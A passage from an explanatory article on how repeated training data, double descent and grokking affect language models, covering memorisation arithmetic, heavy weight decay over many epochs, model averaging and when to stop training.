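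Hernandez and colleagues explain with simple arithmetic why a small share of the data can do so much harm. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million has about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated 10% perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly lower than 2.0, so training favors the change even though the model gets worse at predicting new text.

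They suspect that the damage peaks when the model can memorise the repeated text but only by using a large part of its capacity. Later measurements by Morris and colleagues make this less certain, because memorising 100 million tokens at 2.9 bits each would take only about a tenth of the capacity of an 800-million-parameter model. Memorising may instead interfere with particular parts of the network.

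Hernandez and colleagues found some evidence for such interference when they tested how well models could copy, by giving them the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel eleven times in a row. When repeated data made up 3% of the training data, at the most harmful number of repetitions, some models copied as poorly as normal models a third of their size, although their general test loss was like that of a model only about 15% smaller. Copying works for any text, so the repetition damaged a general skill. It also weakened induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence and copying what came next.

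### Many epochs with strong weight decay

Repeating training text may become harder to avoid. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. They therefore asked how best to train on a fixed amount of text if computing power were unlimited.

Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens. That is 1.3 to 0.14 tokens per parameter, which is around or past the threshold in the rough calculation above. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, training for too many epochs raised the loss on new text. So did using too many parameters, even with the best number of epochs for each size. The model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, but it was the largest they trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether an even larger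 model would have improved again.

They then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. The loss now fell steadily with size, as the theory of ridge regression predicts when the penalty is well chosen. It approximately followed

0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. On this formula, no single model trained in this way would get below 3.43, however large it was. The limit is uncertain because the formula has three adjustable numbers and Kim and colleagues fitted it to only four model sizes.

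Averaging the predictions of separately trained models helped further, and three models with 300 million parameters each did better together than the estimated limit for a single model. Averaging had also helped Nakkiran and colleagues' networks near the threshold.

### Are the phenomena worth studying?

The position paper classes double descent and grokking as edge cases, surprising effects that rarely cause problems for people building real systems. It notes that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed, and that researchers usually had to make the initial weights much larger to produce it outside arithmetic. It still considers such effects worth studying as simple tests of general theories about deep learning that need few resources. It opposes explanations that each cover a single effect and predict nothing else.

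A quantity that tracks test performance does not necessarily explain it. To illustrate this, Jeffares and van der Schaar rounded the parameters of some networks and counted the prime numbers among them. The count tracked test performance in both double descent and grokking, but nobody would conclude that prime numbers help networks to generalise. Jeffares and van der Schaar prefer research that yields usable tools, such as the more stable softmax that Prieto and colleagues developed while studying grokking.

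They consider the objection that nobody can know in advance which theory will be useful. They reply that researchers and funders already make such guesses, and that a noisy guess is better than a random one.

Double descent may be rare in practice only because text has been plentiful. Hernandez and colleagues produced it by repeating a small part of an otherwise normal dataset, which made a model perform like one half its size. If developers run short of new text, they will train closer to the interpolation threshold, and double descent could become a common problem.

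This objection refutes the claim that double descent is irrelevant in practice, but it supports the paper's main recommendation. The theory relevant to Kim and colleagues' result is about regularisation in general, and it would be useful even if nobody had ever plotted a double descent curve. The theory agrees with their result, but they found their settings by systematic search, not from the theory. The objection is much weaker for grokking, because Li and colleagues' evidence does not show overfitting followed by recovery.

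### When to stop training

If a model sees each text about once, neither grokking nor double descent is a reason to keep training in the hope of a late recovery. Its loss on new text should keep falling as long as it gets new text, so the decision to stop depends mainly on cost. However, the position paper cites studies in which performance on unfamiliar kinds of data, or resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, kept improving after ordinary validation performance had levelled off. Developers who care about these abilities need to test them directly.

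When text is repeated, the average training loss can hide the harm this does. Hernandez and colleagues recommend tracking the loss on the repeated text separately, because the repetition is probably doing harm if that loss approaches zero. Training past the peak in test loss helped in their experiments, so a rising test loss does not prove that further training is useless. But models trained only on new text avoided the damage, so removing duplicates is a better first step than waiting for a second descent.

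If data must be repeated, the best stopping point depends on the regularisation. With tuned weight decay, Kim and colleagues' models did best after 8 or 16 epochs, depending on their size. Models intended for averaging did better with about twice as many epochs and half the weight decay, even though each one then overfitted more. These settings may not transfer to other kinds of training. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text, repeating the data helped but stronger weight decay did not.
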